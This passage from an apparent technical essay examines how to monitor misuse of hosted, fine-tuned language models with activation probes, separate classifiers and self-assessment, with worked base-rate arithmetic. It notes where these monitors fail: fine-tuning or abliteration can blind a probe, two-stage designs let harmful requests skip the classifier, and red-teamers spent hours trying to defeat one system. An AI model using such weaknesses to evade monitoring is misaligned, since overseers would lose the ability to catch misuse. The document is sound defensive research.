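smoothed score at token t = (z at t + z at t−1 + … + z at t−15) / 16

They then weight each token's error in proportion to the exponential of the token's smoothed score. Tokens that look harmless get almost no weight, so the probe can score the innocent beginning of a harmful exchange as harmless without penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange gets a large weight, which is appropriate because one alarm is enough to stop an answer.

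Cunningham and colleagues ran the full system on real traffic from December 2025 to January 2026 in a shadow deployment, which records what a system would do without letting it act. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system ultimately flagged 0.05% of queries. It used about a fortieth of the compute needed for a separate classifier to read every exchange. People spent roughly 1,700 hours trying to defeat the system and found one serious weakness, but no method that worked on all eight target questions.

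Anthropic has since used probes to monitor for cyber misuse too. According to *Section 3*, an outside summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, probes monitor that model for several categories of use, including prohibited ones.

These systems are good evidence that probes can work on real traffic with little extra compute. But each developer fitted the probe to its own model and controlled that model's weights. Neither study tested the probe on a copy that someone else had fine-tuned.

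### Why most alarms are false

Harmful requests are rare, and this makes a detector's alarms much less reliable than its error rates suggest. Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a monitor catches 95% of harmful requests and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. A million requests then contain 100 harmful ones, of which the monitor catches 95. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless requests, or 9,999. The share of alarms that are correct is

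95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%

More than 99 of every 100 flagged requests are harmless. An operator who blocked all of them would block about 10,000 harmless requests to stop 95 harmful ones. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from the example's 1% to about 0.01%.

These assumed error rates are not pessimistic. The Gemini probe missed 8.6% of short attacks and flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. If 1 request in 10,000 were an attack, about 1.3% of the probe's flags would be correct. Anthropic's final flag rate of 0.05% is much lower, but with the same share of attacks, at most a fifth of its flags could be correct.

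A second detector can remove most of the false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are unrelated, checking the 10,094 flagged requests leaves about 90 harmful and 100 harmless ones, so nearly half of the remaining alarms are correct. The gain would be much smaller if both detectors made the same mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than the scores of two separate classifiers agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers.

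The threshold should depend on how serious each kind of mistake is. In choosing theirs, Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of missed attacks, because attacks are rare. They gave false alarms on legitimate security questions less weight than missed attacks, because they considered occasional mistakes on those questions acceptable.

A company that hosts fine-tuned models can also measure the alarm rate of each copy. If 10% of the requests to one copy are harmful, the monitor in the example flags 10.4% of its traffic, compared with about 1% for an ordinary copy, and more than nine in ten of those alarms are correct. A high alarm rate could therefore identify an abused copy, even though a single alarm is weak evidence. Some legitimate customers, such as a laboratory or a security firm, would also have high alarm rates, so a high rate justifies investigating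 the copy but doesn't prove misuse.

### Fitting the monitor to an altered copy

The first choice is whether to keep the original model's probe or refit it. A frozen probe needs no further training and often still ranks requests well after an attack, but *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports that a refit probe can work even after training that defeats the original. Refitting is also quick. For Sentinel, recording the activations and training the classifier took about 5 minutes for an 8-billion-parameter model and 19 minutes for a 72-billion-parameter one.

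If the frozen probe does much worse than the refit one on the same labelled prompts, training has changed how the copy represents harm. Harmless fine-tuning can also cause this, so the gap isn't enough by itself to identify an attack, but the company can use it to choose which copies to test more closely.

Either probe needs a threshold set for the altered copy. An operator can score harmless prompts on that copy and choose the threshold that gives the permitted false-alarm rate. This requires many prompts when the permitted rate is low. If none of n harmless prompts raises an alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 prompts.

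Setting the threshold on the customer's own traffic is convenient but risky. If many of the requests to a copy are harmful, the threshold will treat harmful use as normal. A fixed set of harmless prompts avoids this but may not resemble the requests a hospital or a law firm sends. An operator could add harmless examples from the customer's field to the fixed set, after someone has checked them.

The best layer and token to probe depend on the expected attack. The middle layers suit a single frozen probe, as Leong and colleagues proposed for Llama 2. Cunningham and colleagues compared probes on different numbers of layers and found that the one reading every layer worked best, but their model had not been attacked. On an altered copy, a probe that reads every layer would also depend on the layers that had changed most, so refitting it would matter more.

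The end of the user's instruction is a safer place to probe for harm than the end of the whole prompt, where a probe may pick up refusal and a defence such as INSEP may weaken the harm signal. Averaging over all the prompt's tokens is a poor alternative. Liu and colleagues tried it on one test set and got an accuracy of 0.332, about 0.6 lower than with the final token.

A prompt monitor can stop a request before the model writes anything, but it can't use the harm signal that *HARC* found returning during the answer. Anthropic's tests with text classifiers also support monitoring both the prompt and the answer. A classifier that judged them together allowed about half as many serious breaches per attempt as two classifiers that judged them separately. However, monitoring the answer requires the monitor to keep running while the model writes, and every additional token is another opportunity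 for a false alarm.

### A separate classifier instead

The main objection to using the harm signal as a monitor is that a separate classifier runs on its own weights, so fine-tuning or abliterating the chat model cannot change it. One classifier can serve every customer's copy without refitting, even when a copy's activations have changed. Hossain and colleagues found that guard models can themselves break down after fine-tuning on harmless data, so the operator has to avoid fine-tuning the classifier.

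This is probably reason enough to choose a separate classifier for a company that has few users, or one that hosts many altered copies of a model and can't test them all. At a larger scale, cost becomes important. Kramár and colleagues point out that a monitor as capable as the model it watches could double the cost of running the service. An earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers added 23% to that cost. A linear probe needs much less computation because it uses activations that the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all the layers of Google's Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters.

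The accuracy results don't show whether a probe or a separate language model is the better monitor. Anthropic's probe blocked nearly as many attacks in a test set as a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The Gemini probe did better than the separate language model on some kinds of input and worse on others. Activations may also contain information that is hard to recover from the text. Kramár and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes defended better than language models against requests written in cipher, presumably because the monitored model has to decode a request before it can answer.

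The two developers use both a probe and a separate classifier, but a hosting company should be careful about copying this two-stage design, because the classifier checks only the requests that the probe flags. If fine-tuning has left the probe unable to detect harm, harmful requests won't reach the classifier, and the system loses the protection the classifier was supposed to provide. Sending the classifier a random sample of the requests that the probe doesn't flag would reduce this risk. A 1% sample would miss most isolated harmful requests, but if 10% of the requests to a fine-tuned copy were harmful, the sample would include about ten harmful ones for every 10,000 requests.

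A company could also run each conversation through the untouched original model and apply a frozen probe there. Fel and colleagues used a frozen copy this way to score answers during training. The probe and its threshold would stay valid whatever the customer did to the other copy. The original only has to process the conversation, which takes less compute than generating an answer, but the method still loses most of the compute savings a probe normally offers.

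Anthropic has introduced another option, in which it prompts Claude after each response to judge whether the exchange was potentially harmful and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Since June 2026, the method has also revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

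Self-assessment suits a developer monitoring its own model better than a company hosting altered copies, because it relies on the model's stated judgment of whether a request is harmful. Kabir and Tiganj found that this judgment was badly damaged in models trained on harmful answers. A hosted copy trained this way might therefore fail to flag a harmful request that a refit probe would still detect.
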